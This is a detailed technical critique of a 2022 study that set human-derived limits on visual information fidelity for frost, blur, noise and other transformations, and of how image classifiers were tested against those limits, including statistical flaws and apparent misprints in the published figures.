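Computing VIF requires the unaltered original image. A tester who adds artificial frost to a clear photograph has that original, but a car's vision system can't check while driving whether frost on the windscreen is within the range its maker tested, because it has no clear version of the scene. For the same reason, nobody can score photographs taken in real fog without a matching clear picture.

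Some metrics don't need an original image, but they don't yet fill this gap. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested four of them on ImageNet-C. They compared the scores with the accuracy of three classifiers using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. When they used a second classifier's confidence as the quality score, the correlations rose to between 0.61 and 0.98. That score might be useful for triggering a warning in a car, but it would be a strange way to set a human limit because it measures how hard an image is for a machine.

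The measure also works only for changes in pixel values that leave everything in place, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. VIF compares each small window with the same window in the original. If the picture rotates by a few degrees, most windows no longer match, *g* drops towards 0, and the score indicates heavy damage to a picture that anyone could still recognise. The 2020 paper introduced equivariance to deal with rotation, scaling and movement, so the equivariance half of the scheme still has no way of setting limits.

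Covering part of an object causes the opposite error. Suppose a pedestrian fills 2% of a picture and a program paints that area grey. If the information is spread fairly evenly across the picture, visual change is about 0.02, even though the only thing that mattered has disappeared. In 2020, Hu and colleagues listed shadows that cover part of an object as an open question. Other metrics that average over the whole picture have the same weakness. SSIM, an older and widely used metric, doesn't distinguish damage to an important object from damage to the background (*Rethinking Communication Metrics*, 2026).

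Another gap is that the version of VIF that Sheikh and Bovik tested uses only brightness, not colour. A program that follows it would give a visual change of 0 to a picture in which a red traffic light has turned green, if the two colours are equally bright.

### Quality and recognition

Even within its scope, VIF predicts how good a picture looks. Sheikh and Bovik tested it against ratings of 779 altered pictures, made by applying five kinds of distortion to 29 photographs. About 20 to 25 people rated each picture from "Bad" to "Excellent" according to how visible and annoying the flaws were, and were not asked what the picture showed. After a standard curve-fitting step, VIF's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.949, compared with 0.826 for a measure based on mean squared error.

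In their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues print a blurred photograph of a car and remark that people have no problem recognising the car. Its visual change is 0.985, meaning that by this metric almost all the visual information is gone. One likely reason for the high score is that Sheikh and Bovik's program adds up only the finest bands. Blur removes those first, while the car's outline is in the coarser ones.

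Dividing by the original's information causes another problem. Sheikh and Bovik give the example of an altered picture that still carries 2.0 bits per pixel. Visual change is about 0.05 if the original had 2.1 bits per pixel, and 0.6 if it had 5.0. In the second case, the picture will disappoint a viewer who knows what the original looked like. But someone who only has to find the car may do equally well in both cases, because the altered picture carries the same amount of information in each.

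A given score also doesn't mean the same thing for every transformation. When Sheikh and Bovik plotted ratings against VIF for each kind of distortion, the curves lay close together for good and medium pictures but spread apart for poor ones, where recognition starts to fail. Hu and colleagues later used people's answers to estimate how much visual change each transformation could cause before human accuracy fell. On ImageNet photographs, these limits range from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur, so no single cut-off on visual change could have replaced them.

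VIF has done poorly in recent tests of metrics against basic facts about eyesight. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 metrics with simple patterns whose visibility to people is well known. They gave each metric an alignment score, which is close to 1 if the metric's output rises in step with visibility. On plain grey backgrounds, a simplified version of VIF that works directly on pixels came last with 0.019, while the best metric, ColorVideoVDP, scored 0.89.

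That test is a little unfair to VIF, because a plain grey field contains no information to lose, so the denominator of VIF's ratio is almost zero. The masking tests suit VIF better because they put the pattern on top of stripes or noise, but it scored only 0.297 and 0.38 on them, fourth from the bottom both times. VIF's statistical model still doesn't quite apply there, since stripes aren't natural photographs. But Sheikh and Bovik also knowingly left out the eye's differing sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, because modelling it would have required knowing the screen and the viewing distance. VIF is a poor guide to whether people can see a faint change, which may be why the 2022 definition used VSNR for that purpose, although Hammou and colleagues didn't test VSNR.

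Shen and colleagues considered newer metrics, such as LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images using features learned by a neural network. They kept VIF because it is well established, quick to compute and still competitive at predicting quality ratings. They also worried that a learned metric may work only for images like those it was trained on, in ways that are hard to foresee, whereas the changes VIF covers are clear from its mathematics. Another argument for their choice is that LPIPS comes in versions built on AlexNet and VGG, which are themselves image classifiers, so it might miss the same damage that classifiers miss.

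The 2025 results only partly support the worry about learned metrics. LPIPS did very well on masking, with scores of 0.879 and 0.839 for the AlexNet version, but two other learned metrics responded erratically to faint patterns. Adding a learned component to ColorVideoVDP lowered its score on plain backgrounds from 0.89 to 0.671 in one variant and 0.259 in another. The unmodified ColorVideoVDP, which is an explicit model of human vision rather than a learned metric, beat VIF on every test that Hammou and colleagues ran on both. It looks like a natural candidate for a better version of visual change, although nobody has shown that it predicts recognition.

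Much of the recent work on image quality and recognition concerns machines. *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) cites a database of more than 2.25 million samples in which the usual quality metrics correlate poorly with machine performance on the altered pictures, and *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) proposes a metric fitted to machines instead. The mismatch is acceptable for a human baseline, because the baseline is meant to find pictures that people can handle and machines can't, and a metric fitted to machines would tend to hide them.

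*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the more relevant warning, from medicine, where people have to find things in pictures. A quality score may not match diagnostic accuracy, because an enhanced scan can score well and still have lost the lesion the doctor was looking for. The paper describes testing the task itself instead, by checking whether doctors can still find the lesion.

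Hu and colleagues took a similar approach in 2022, keeping visual change as the scale but using human answers to set the limit for each transformation. The metric then no longer has to give blur and frost comparable scores. It only has to put pictures with the same transformation roughly in order of difficulty. VIF does better at this, at least for perceived quality. On a 100-point scale, its typical error was about 2.5 points for white noise and 3.4 for blur. But it still has to rank different photographs correctly under the same frost, and quality ratings can't show whether it does, because the raters never had to name what they saw.

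## The 2022 car recognition study and how it turned human answers into limits

For their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues briefly showed about 2,000 people photographs, many of them altered, and asked whether each contained a car. They used the answers to set a limit on visual change for each of eight transformations.

### From a hazard checklist to eight transformations

The 2022 study used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, to choose transformations that matter for safety. HAZOP stands for "hazard and operability", a method in which engineers examine a plant part by part and consider what would happen if some quantity were too high, too low or missing. In CV-HAZOP, the parts are the four from the 2020 paper (light, medium, object and camera, here called the observer) and the algorithm. Each entry combines a part, one of its properties and a guide word such as "less".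 Defocus blur, for example, matches entry 1018, in which the observer focuses less than it should.

The checklist has 1,470 entries. Hu and colleagues dropped those that no single altered picture can represent, such as faults in the algorithm, interactions between several cameras and anything that unfolds over time, which left 954. They then went through ImageNet-C and Albumentations, a software library for altering pictures, and found 50 transformations, of which 45 matched an entry. Only 31 of these come in continuous strengths, which the method needs because the limit is a point on a continuous scale. Conversion to greyscale, for example, is either on or off.

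The checklist has 954 entries, so almost any transformation matches one. *Transformations Collection*, the list in the study's online supplement, marks only four transformations as irrelevant, including sepia toning and a colour adjustment for training networks. The checklist gives a reason for including frost or blur, but it ruled out few transformations.

Most of the narrowing came from using one transformation per checklist entry, which cut the number from 31 to eight. Frost shares its entry (the texture of the medium) with fog, snow and the blur of frosted glass, so it represents all four. Gaussian noise likewise represents three other kinds of noise. This saves money, but the Tübingen results on two similar kinds of noise suggest that a classifier that works in frost could still fail in fog. None of the eight alters the object itself, although changes to the object are one of the checklist's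 five parts.

### Car or not car

Hu and colleagues used the procedure from Tübingen but cut the possible answers from 16 to two, "car" and "not car", because they couldn't afford more categories. Participants worked online through Mechanical Turk.

For each transformation, the team made 1,000 pairs of an ImageNet photograph and a copy altered with randomly chosen settings. Five people judged each original and five judged each copy. That gives 5,000 answers on altered pictures per transformation, or 40,000 across all eight, plus another 40,000 on the originals. According to *Obtaining Human Experiment Data*, another page of the supplement, the workers saw the pictures in batches of 20 and had to pass a qualification test and sanity checks. The team discarded the answers of anyone who failed either. Each person contributed about 40 answers on average, so no single observer could sway the results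 as one could at Tübingen.

The answers on the original pictures are needed because people make mistakes even on clear pictures when they see them for a fifth of a second. The people who provided ImageNet's official labels could look for as long as they liked, so comparing answers on frosted pictures with those labels alone would make errors caused by the short viewing time look like effects of the frost.

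Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 16. A viewer who can't make out anything is still right half the time, and viewers don't have to identify what a picture shows if it isn't a car. This probably helps explain why some of the limits are so high. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a car and seeing one that isn't there, although the two mistakes have different consequences on a road.

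Hu and colleagues argue that such data take little time to collect. They compare 1,000 seconds of viewing time per transformation with 600,000 seconds for labelling a training set of 100,000 pictures three times. The 1,000 seconds exclude the time for the mask, the click and the original pictures. At the Tübingen pace of about 2.2 seconds per trial, all 10,000 answers for one transformation would take roughly six hours, still less than 4% of the labelling time.

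### Correctness preservation and prediction preservation

The study defines two requirements, one about being right and one about being consistent. Let *f* be the classifier, *f*\* the correct labels and *P<sub>X</sub>* the population of original pictures. Applying a transformation *T* with random settings produces a population of altered pictures, and *P<sub>T,t</sub>* is the part of it whose visual change is at most *t*. The measure *m* is accuracy. Correctness preservation requires

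$$m(f,f^*,P_{T,t_c})\ \ge\ m(f,f^*,P_X)$$

where *t<sub>c</sub>* is the end of the human-tolerated range for accuracy. The classifier must be at least as accurate on pictures altered within that range as it is on the originals.

Prediction preservation compares the classifier's label for an original, *f*(*x*), with its label for the altered copy, *f*(*x*′). Let *d* be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. The average agreement is

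$$s(f,P)=1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim P}\big[d(f(x),f(x'))\big]$$

A classifier normally agrees with itself every time on an unaltered picture, so using the originals as the standard would mean demanding 100% agreement after every change. Hu and colleagues thought that this might be impossible to achieve. They compare the classifier with its own performance on barely altered pictures instead, those with a visual change of at most a small value *ε*:

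$$s(f,P_{T,t_p})\ \ge\ s(f,P_{T,\varepsilon})$$

Here *t<sub>p</sub>* is the end of the human-tolerated range for predictions. For the human data, the study set *ε* so that 5% of the pairs fell below it.

A small example in the paper shows that a model can meet one requirement and fail the other. ResNet-50 labelled three photographs and two brightened copies of each. It got one of the three originals and two of the six copies right, so its accuracy was one third on both sets and it met correctness preservation. It kept its label on all three slightly brightened copies (100%) but on only five of the six copies overall (83%), so it failed prediction preservation. The reliability distance, which is the required score minus the achieved one, was 0 for correctness and 0.17 for prediction.

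Hu and colleagues point out in a poster about the study that a classifier can keep its accuracy while getting different pictures right before and after the change. A classifier that meets only prediction preservation may keep its wrong labels and change some of its right ones. Developers can check prediction preservation on raw footage because they don't need to know the correct labels.

Each rule averages over the whole tolerated range, so poor results near the limit have little effect on the average if random settings seldom produce such strong changes.

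### How the answers became limits

To find *t<sub>c</sub>*, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change and divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. They fitted a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that smooths out random jumps, and applied a one-sided binomial test in each interval. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing so few right answers if people were as accurate as on the originals. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a significant drop. They found *t<sub>p</sub>* the same way, using agreement instead of accuracy.

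They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images only 32 pixels wide. The table lists all the limits as values of visual change.

| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
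| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the requirements for frost, a classifier's accuracy must not fall while visual change is at most 0.84, and its agreement with its own earlier labels must not fall while visual change is at most 0.91.

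The rule printed in the paper can't have produced these numbers. It selects the smallest *t<sub>k</sub>*, the upper end of interval *k*, for which *p<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 0.05. A large p-value means there is no good evidence of a drop in human performance, and very slight changes hardly ever cause a drop, so the first interval would nearly always qualify. The limit would then be 0.1 with ten intervals or 0.01 with a hundred. The paper also describes *p<sub>k</sub>* as the probability that human performance is below its original level. Under a literal reading, that probability would be around one half when nothing has changed, so the first interval would qualify again.

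The rule makes sense with either of two small corrections. If "≥" becomes "<", the rule selects the first interval with a significant drop. If "smallest" becomes "largest", it selects the last interval without one. The two corrections give nearly the same limit when accuracy falls steadily, but could give quite different limits when it fluctuates.

A misprint is the likeliest explanation for the odd rule, which was evidently meant to test for a significant drop. Elsewhere the paper describes the limits as the points where human performance drops significantly. *Reliability Requirements*, a web page accompanying later work that extends the method to object detection, describes the same test as checking whether performance is below the original level "with sufficient statistical significance". The paragraph with the odd rule also prints *t<sub>c</sub>* where it must mean *t<sub>p</sub>*.

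The published code's documentation doesn't settle the matter. *Requirement checking method* covers the programs that test classifiers, not the one that calculates human limits. The supplement's front page, *Overview of our requirement instantiation and checking methods*, lists that program separately, and anyone who wants to reuse the limits should check the rule in its code.

The paper gives conflicting limits for brightness. The text has 0.8 for correctness and 0.86 for prediction, but the table has 0.87 for both. The figures in the text don't match the CIFAR-10 limits either. Whether the correctness requirement applies to a picture with a visual change of 0.85 depends on which number is right.

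### Why a small study makes a strict requirement

The limit marks the point where the experiment could detect a drop, so it depends on how many answers the experimenters collected. This is a larger weakness than a misprint, which is easy to correct.

Suppose that people get a share *p* of the originals right and that an interval contains *n* answers. The smallest drop that counts as significant is roughly

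$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where 1.645 is the value that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds 5% of the time. With *p* = 95%, this comes to about 5 percentage points for 50 answers and about 1.6 points for 500.

The paper's description of the procedure does not specify the number of intervals, but limits such as 0.67, 0.87 and 0.94 would fit a hundred intervals of width 0.01. The 5,000 answers for one transformation would then average 50 per interval, compared with 500 if there were only ten intervals, so both sample sizes are realistic.

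A 5-point drop in accuracy doubles the number of mistakes if people are normally wrong on 5% of pictures. If half the pictures show cars and all the extra mistakes are missed cars, people miss one more car in every ten. By an exact calculation, 50 answers must include at least six errors for the result to be significant. A true fall from 95% to 90% would produce six or more errors only about 38% of the time.

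Suppose human accuracy stays at 95% up to a visual change of 0.6, then falls by half a point for every further 0.01. The drop becomes detectable at about 0.63 with 500 answers in each interval, but only at about 0.70 with 50. With the same people and pictures, the smaller study therefore gives a wider human-tolerated range. Classifiers then have to keep their full accuracy up to 0.70, where people have already lost 5 points.

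People might well fail this requirement, even though it is supposed to be fair because they can meet it. The classifier must not lose any accuracy, while people may lose some as long as nobody can prove it.

The actual procedure is more complicated than this calculation. Smoothing estimates each interval's value partly from neighbouring intervals, so 50 answers may give as much information as a larger number would without smoothing. But a binomial test needs a simple count of right and wrong answers, and a smoothed value isn't one. The answers also aren't independent, because five people judged each picture. If all five misjudge one confusing photograph, that accounts for five of the six errors needed for a significant result.

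Testing many intervals adds false alarms, which make the range too short. In the exact calculation, an interval of 50 answers has nearly a 4% chance of a significant result when nothing has changed, so without smoothing, 20 such intervals would produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. However, the chance of a false alarm in any one interval stays at or below 5% no matter how many answers there are, while more answers make smaller drops detectable, so more data would still tend to lower the limit.

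Setting a margin in advance would solve this problem. Before collecting any data, the developer decides how large a loss would matter, say 2 percentage points. The tolerated range then extends only as far as the data show, with 95% confidence, that people have lost less than 2 points. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority margin. The classifier should also be allowed to lose up to 2 points within the range.

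With a margin, the limit estimates the visual change at which people have lost 2 points. A larger study would make this estimate more precise, instead of steadily lowering the limit towards the change at which a drop first appears. Too little data would now shorten the range, because the experimenters couldn't show that the loss was small enough.

A developer could then get an easy requirement by running a tiny study, so the rule would also need a minimum sample size. If people are 95% accurate and the transformation doesn't reduce their accuracy, an interval needs about 730 independent answers for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. The 5,000 answers per transformation would fill only six such intervals, far fewer than a hundred. A margin of 5 points would need only about 120 answers per interval, but it would also allow human error to double, from 5% to 10%.

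### One photograph, two people

In the study by Hu and colleagues, no participant saw more than one version of a photograph. This is sensible when measuring accuracy, because someone who has just seen a clear picture of a car may recognise the frosted copy from memory. But it is a problem for prediction preservation, which requires one observer to keep the same label, because different people labelled the original and the copy.

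People sometimes disagree about a photograph even when it hasn't been altered. If each viewer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, two viewers of the same clear photograph agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. The human score for prediction preservation therefore reflects ordinary disagreement between people as well as the effect of frost.

The comparison with barely altered pictures removes some of this, since it also involves different people. But agreement falls less than accuracy does, and it is noisier. If frost reduces accuracy by 5 points, from 95% to 90%, agreement falls by only 4.5 points, from 90.5% to 86%. With 50 answers, agreement has to fall by about 6.8 points before the test detects the change, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy of about 7.6 points.

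This may be why the frost limit is higher for prediction (0.91) than for correctness (0.84). That order would make no sense if the measurements were exact and came from a single consistent observer. Every right answer that turns wrong is also a changed label, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of labels that change. The CIFAR-10 limits for brightness and contrast are also higher for prediction than for correctness.

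Contrast on ImageNet shows the opposite pattern, with a limit of 0.77 for correctness and only 0.28 for prediction. Perhaps lower contrast did change people's labels early on, with new mistakes and new right answers cancelling out. But the baseline could also be at fault, because it rests on the least altered 5% of 1,000 pairs, which is only 50 pairs. Even if these provided 250 independent comparisons, chance could easily move the baseline by 3 points, and the binomial test treats it as known exactly. If the baseline happened to be too high, harmless dips would look significant. The corresponding CIFAR-10 limit is 0.86, so 0.28 is unlikely to reflect a general human sensitivity to contrast.

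The existing answers could provide a better baseline. Five people judged each original photograph, so each one provides ten pairs of answers to compare. The agreement within these pairs would show how much people differ when the visual change is zero, using all 1,000 photographs instead of 50. To find out how often frost changes a person's answer, experimenters would have to show the same person both versions, preferably days apart. They would also need to show some people the same original twice, because people sometimes contradict themselves.

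### How far the limits carry over

Repeating a human experiment for every new set of test pictures would be expensive, so Hu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on which photographs they had used. They drew two random subsets, each containing 60% of the pictures, and refitted the curves. For all eight transformations, the 83% confidence intervals of the subset curves overlapped with those of the full data. They concluded that the limits can be reused for new pictures from the same source.

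The evidence is weaker than it looks because each subset is a large part of the full set, so the curves could hardly have differed much. Wider confidence intervals also overlap more easily, so a study with less data is more likely to pass. The limit could change even if the curve did not. With 60% of the answers, the smallest detectable drop in the earlier example rises from about 5 points to 6.5, which would tend to raise the limit. Splitting the photographs into two separate halves and comparing their limits would be a more convincing test.

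The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that limits measured on one dataset cannot always be reused on another. All four correctness limits are lower than on ImageNet, with frost falling from 0.84 to 0.61 and JPEG compression from 0.94 to 0.60. This is expected because a picture 32 pixels wide already looks blurry and has little detail to lose. Part of the gap may come from the metric, because VIF is computed from far fewer coefficients in such a small picture, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing at both sizes.

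Hu and colleagues accept that human data apply only to the task, class of transformations and population of images for which they were collected. They give the example of reusing data for road scenes from the same geographic area, taken by cameras with the same resolution and image quality. A manufacturer that fits a sharper camera or enters a new region would have to test people again.

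## The 2022 test of thirteen classifiers against the human limits

After setting a limit for each transformation, Hu and colleagues tested ready-made classifiers against it. They count 13 models, though their results table lists 14 names, seven for ImageNet and seven for CIFAR-10. All date from 2021 or earlier. None met either requirement with 95% confidence under any transformation. Much of this failure comes from the pass rule, which even a model that lost no accuracy would nearly always fail.

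### The check as an algorithm

A program can run the whole check once it has the model, a set of original images, a transformation and the human limit for that transformation. Checking correctness preservation also requires the correct labels for the images.

1. Draw a batch of *k* originals at random, putting each picture back after drawing it so that it can come up again.
2. Alter each picture with random settings, keeping the visual change within the limit.
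3. Run the model on the originals and the altered copies.
4. Repeat for *n* batches, then take the average and the standard deviation of the batch scores.
5. Subtract the achieved score from the required one to get the reliability distance, and combine the two standard deviations into its spread.
6. Pass the model only if the distance plus 1.645 times the spread is zero or less.

For correctness preservation, with *m*<sub>0</sub> as the accuracy on the originals and *m<sub>t</sub>* as the accuracy on the altered copies, the last two steps are

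$$\Delta m=m_0-m_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_t^2},\qquad \text{pass if}\ \ \Delta m+1.645\,\sigma\le 0$$

A distance of zero means that the model just meets its target, and a positive distance is how much it has to improve. The distance for prediction preservation is calculated the same way, but with the share of labels kept instead of accuracy. The 1.645 term adds a safety margin. A model can score well because it happened to get easy pictures, so it has to beat its target by enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

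### ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise

The paper's worked example uses 200 batches of 50 pictures. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy copies, a distance of 0.0045, with a spread of 0.0061. The distance plus 1.645 times the spread is 0.0145, so the model fails. It also fails prediction preservation, where the distance is 0.0011 and the spread is 0.0045.

With a spread of 0.0061, a model passes only if its distance is −0.0100 or lower. ResNet-50 would have to be at least one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which is impossible because its clean accuracy is only 0.47 points below 100%.

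This is due to the batch size. The table is for a model that is right 99.53% of the time on both clean and noisy pictures, and each picture is treated as an independent draw.

| Pictures per batch | Spread (percentage points) | Lead on noisy pictures needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.37 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A model with a perfect score on the noisy pictures adds no spread there, but the clean pictures still contribute theirs. By the same calculation, even that model would need batches of about 570 pictures to pass. (The published spread doesn't fit the published batch size. Independent batches of 50 would give ResNet-50 a spread of about 0.017, and 0.0061 would fit batches of about 370.)

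Drawing more batches doesn't narrow the spread, because the spread measures how much batches differ from one another. In a standard bootstrap, each batch is as large as the original collection, so the spread shows how precise the overall result is. With batches of 50, it shows how precise a test on 50 pictures would be, even though the program has processed 10,000 pairs.

If the spread measured the uncertainty of the final estimate, a model with no true drop would pass one time in twenty, because the test requires 95% confidence. The average of 200 batches varies far less than a single batch, so in practice such a model would hardly ever pass.

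Very small tests have the opposite problem. *Requirement checking method* lets the user choose the number and size of the batches, and its sample command uses two batches of ten images. In about three of every four such tests, a model as accurate as ResNet-50 would get all 20 originals and all 20 noisy copies right. Its distance and spread would then both be zero, and it would pass. The command presumably only shows how to start the program. But the paper's safeguard, which is to check that two runs with different random draws give similar estimates, wouldn't catch this problem, because two runs without errors give identical estimates.

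### Opposite burdens of proof

People were assumed to be unaffected until the human experiment showed a significant drop in accuracy, whereas a model is assumed to be affected until the data rule out a drop. Too little data therefore makes the test harder for the model to pass in two ways, by extending the range over which it must keep its accuracy and by widening the spread it has to overcome.

A drop in accuracy from 99.53% to 99.08% is enough for ResNet-50 to fail the test for machines, but the rule applied to people would usually miss it. Under that rule, two errors in an interval of 50 pictures count as a significant drop. At 99.08% accuracy, ResNet-50 would make at least two errors in 50 pictures only about 8% of the time.

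People wouldn't pass the rule for classifiers either. If they were 95% accurate on both clean and altered images, and gave 5,000 independent answers on each kind, then to pass they would have to score about 0.7 percentage points higher on the altered images than on the clean ones.

The human limits in this test rest on the mistake of treating a non-significant result as showing no effect. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

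Food safety research had the same problem with the highest dose at which a study finds no significant harm, a quantity much like the human limit. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) note that studies with small groups or insensitive methods tend to produce higher values for this dose. They prefer to fit a curve to all the data, choose a small but relevant change in advance, and use the lower end of the estimate for the dose that causes it. A weak study then gives a lower dose, just as a weak human study with a margin would give a shorter tolerated range.

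The machine's side also needs a margin, because only an infinite sample could show exact equality, as *Through the looking glass* points out about drug trials. For ResNet-50, the 10,000 pairs give a spread of about 0.0012 if treated as independent, which puts the upper bound on its loss at 0.64 points. ResNet-50 would therefore pass with a margin of 1 point but fail with a margin of 0.5 points.

No formula gives the right margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, says that choosing one takes evidence and judgement about the largest acceptable difference, and that researchers should always report their reasons. Differences within the margin can also add up. Treatment B may be nearly as good as A, and C nearly as good as B, while C is worse than A by more than the margin. A carmaker that compared each software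 update only with the previous one would run the same risk.

### What the models scored

The published results cover four transformations on each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest reliability distance among the models, in percentage points.

| Dataset and transformation | Correctness preservation | Prediction preservation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 0.84 to 8.03 | 1.94 to 10.30 |
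| CIFAR-10, brightness | 1.79 to 3.73 | 3.87 to 6.45 |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 1.90 to 5.34 | 1.74 to 4.30 |
| CIFAR-10, JPEG compression | 2.14 to 5.93 | 2.17 to 6.25 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.11 to 0.45 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| ImageNet, frost | 0.20 to 0.50 | −0.27 to 0.20 |
| ImageNet, brightness | 0.12 to 0.39 | −0.50 to 0.63 |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 0.27 to 0.53 | −0.17 to 0.51 |

The paper misprints the distance for the model ANT_SIN under defocus blur as 0.053. This report uses 0.0053, the difference between the two scores printed beside it.

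The CIFAR-10 models clearly lose accuracy. A loss of 8 points is too large to be sampling error, and a better pass rule would fail those models too. The ImageNet results are much harder to interpret. Seven of the 24 distances on prediction preservation are negative, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that some models are close to passing and that the requirements can be satisfied.

These distances depend on an imprecise target, the share of labels that each model keeps on barely altered pictures. If the machine test used the same cut-off as the human one, the least altered 5%, then only 500 of the 10,000 pairs count toward the target, and one changed label moves it by 0.002. Of the 24 published targets for ImageNet, 23 are multiples of 0.002, which is consistent with this. A target of 0.996 based on 500 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.0028, which is larger in magnitude than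 all but one of the negative distances.

The exception is ANT_SIN under brightness, with a target of 0.993, a score of 0.998 and a distance of −0.005. Its target is also the only one that isn't a multiple of 0.002. The target and score may well be swapped, in which case the model missed its target by 0.005.

The negative distances give little support to the claim that the requirements can be satisfied. The claim is trivially true in one sense, because a program that answers "not car" to every picture keeps all its labels, has a distance and a spread of zero, and passes prediction preservation. A developer would therefore also need to set a minimum accuracy on the originals. It is less clear whether a useful classifier can pass, and Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether training on pictures from the whole tolerated range would be enough. It might be if the requirements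 allowed a margin, but without one, the developer has to show that the model's performance doesn't drop at all, even on pictures from which noise or blur has removed information.

### New faults or misprints?

Hu and colleagues also ranked the models by reliability distance and compared this with their ranking by accuracy on ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. They count it as a newly discovered fault if a model ranks lower by reliability distance than on the benchmark. They argue that these benchmarks are weighted towards mild changes. Shen and colleagues later tried to correct this with test images spread over the full range of visual change.

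The paper's first example is RLAT, a network trained to resist adversarial patterns. RLAT ranks first of seven for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C and, according to the paper's text, at the bottom under the new method. But the paper's results table places it fifth for correctness and first for prediction.

The second example is RLATAugMixNoJSD, a relative of RLAT. It ranks second for JPEG compression on the benchmark and for correctness, but last for prediction. Hu and colleagues interpret this as high accuracy with inconsistent labels.

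The error rates cast doubt on both figures. With only two possible labels, every changed label turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. RLAT mislabeled 0.73% of the originals and 5.57% of the compressed copies, so at least 4.84% of its labels changed and it kept at most 95.16%, but the table lists 97.73%. RLATAugMixNoJSD mislabeled 0.58% of the originals and 3.41% of the copies, so at most 3.99% of its labels changed and it kept at least 96.01%, but the table lists 93.65%.

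Both requirements have the same limit here, a visual change of 0.60, so different ranges can't explain the conflict. The two limits are equal in 26 rows of the table, and 23 of those rows satisfy these bounds. ANT_SIN under brightness, the row with the suspicious order, narrowly violates them, and the two JPEG rows miss by more than 2 points each.

Two entries seem likely to be copying errors. RLAT's accuracy on compressed pictures (0.9443) is identical to another model's in the same list, as is RLATAugMixNoJSD's score for labels kept (0.9365). If only those two entries are wrong, RLAT belongs in first or second place for correctness and RLATAugMixNoJSD in third for prediction. Both would then be close to their benchmark ranks, and neither would show a new fault. Rerunning the published code could settle this.

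The third example is a ResNeXt network trained with two methods for distorting training pictures, AugMix and DeepAugment. Under Gaussian noise it is the most accurate of six models, both on ImageNet-C and by the new method, yet it ranks fifth for prediction preservation. Hu and colleagues again conclude that its predictions are inconsistent, but it kept 99.7% of its labels, more than any other model in the group. It ranks low because its target is 0.998, while the target for the other five is 0.996. If each target rests on 500 pairs, that difference is one label. In that case, if the network had changed one more label on the pictures with the mildest noise, its target would have dropped to 0.996 and it would have tied for first.

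The two rankings can disagree even on identical pictures, because benchmark accuracy depends on how often a model is right, while reliability distance depends on how much its performance drops. To show that the human-tolerated range exposes new faults, a tester would have to use the same score on both sets of pictures. These three examples don't demonstrate this, though the idea is sound, since a benchmark with too few heavily frosted pictures can miss a failure in heavy frost.

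### How many of the pictures show cars

How much a distance of a few thousandths matters depends on what share of the test pictures contain a car, which Hu and colleagues don't report for the machine test. For the human experiment, they drew on 13,000 photographs with cars and 13,000 without. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training pictures in each of its 1,000 categories, so the car photographs probably came from about ten categories. In that case, if the machine test drew at random from all the validation pictures, only about 1 in 100 would show a car.

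If only 1% of the test pictures showed cars, a program that always answered "not car" would score 99%. The ImageNet models scored between 99.07% and 99.59% on altered pictures. Noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. If every extra error was a missed car, the model missed an additional 45% of the cars in a test with 1% cars, or less than 1% of them in a test with equal numbers of cars and other pictures. Accuracies above 99% under heavy noise and blur would be surprising for these networks if half the pictures showed cars, so the 45% figure is plausible, though it may seem extreme.

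Missed cars and false alarms should have separate scores and margins. A 1-point margin on overall accuracy would be reasonable if about half the pictures showed cars, but if only 1% did, a model could miss every car and still be within the margin.

### Equally likely settings

The program is equally likely to choose any setting of a transformation. Hu and colleagues list this as one of their study's weaknesses, since some settings will be more common than others wherever the system is used.

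The assumption isn't neutral, because its effect depends on how the noise is measured. If a tester draws the standard deviation of the noise evenly between 0 and 0.3, half the pictures get a value below 0.15. If the tester instead draws the variance evenly between 0 and 0.09, which covers the same range of noise, only a quarter fall below that level. The second test is harder, so a model could pass the first and fail the second.

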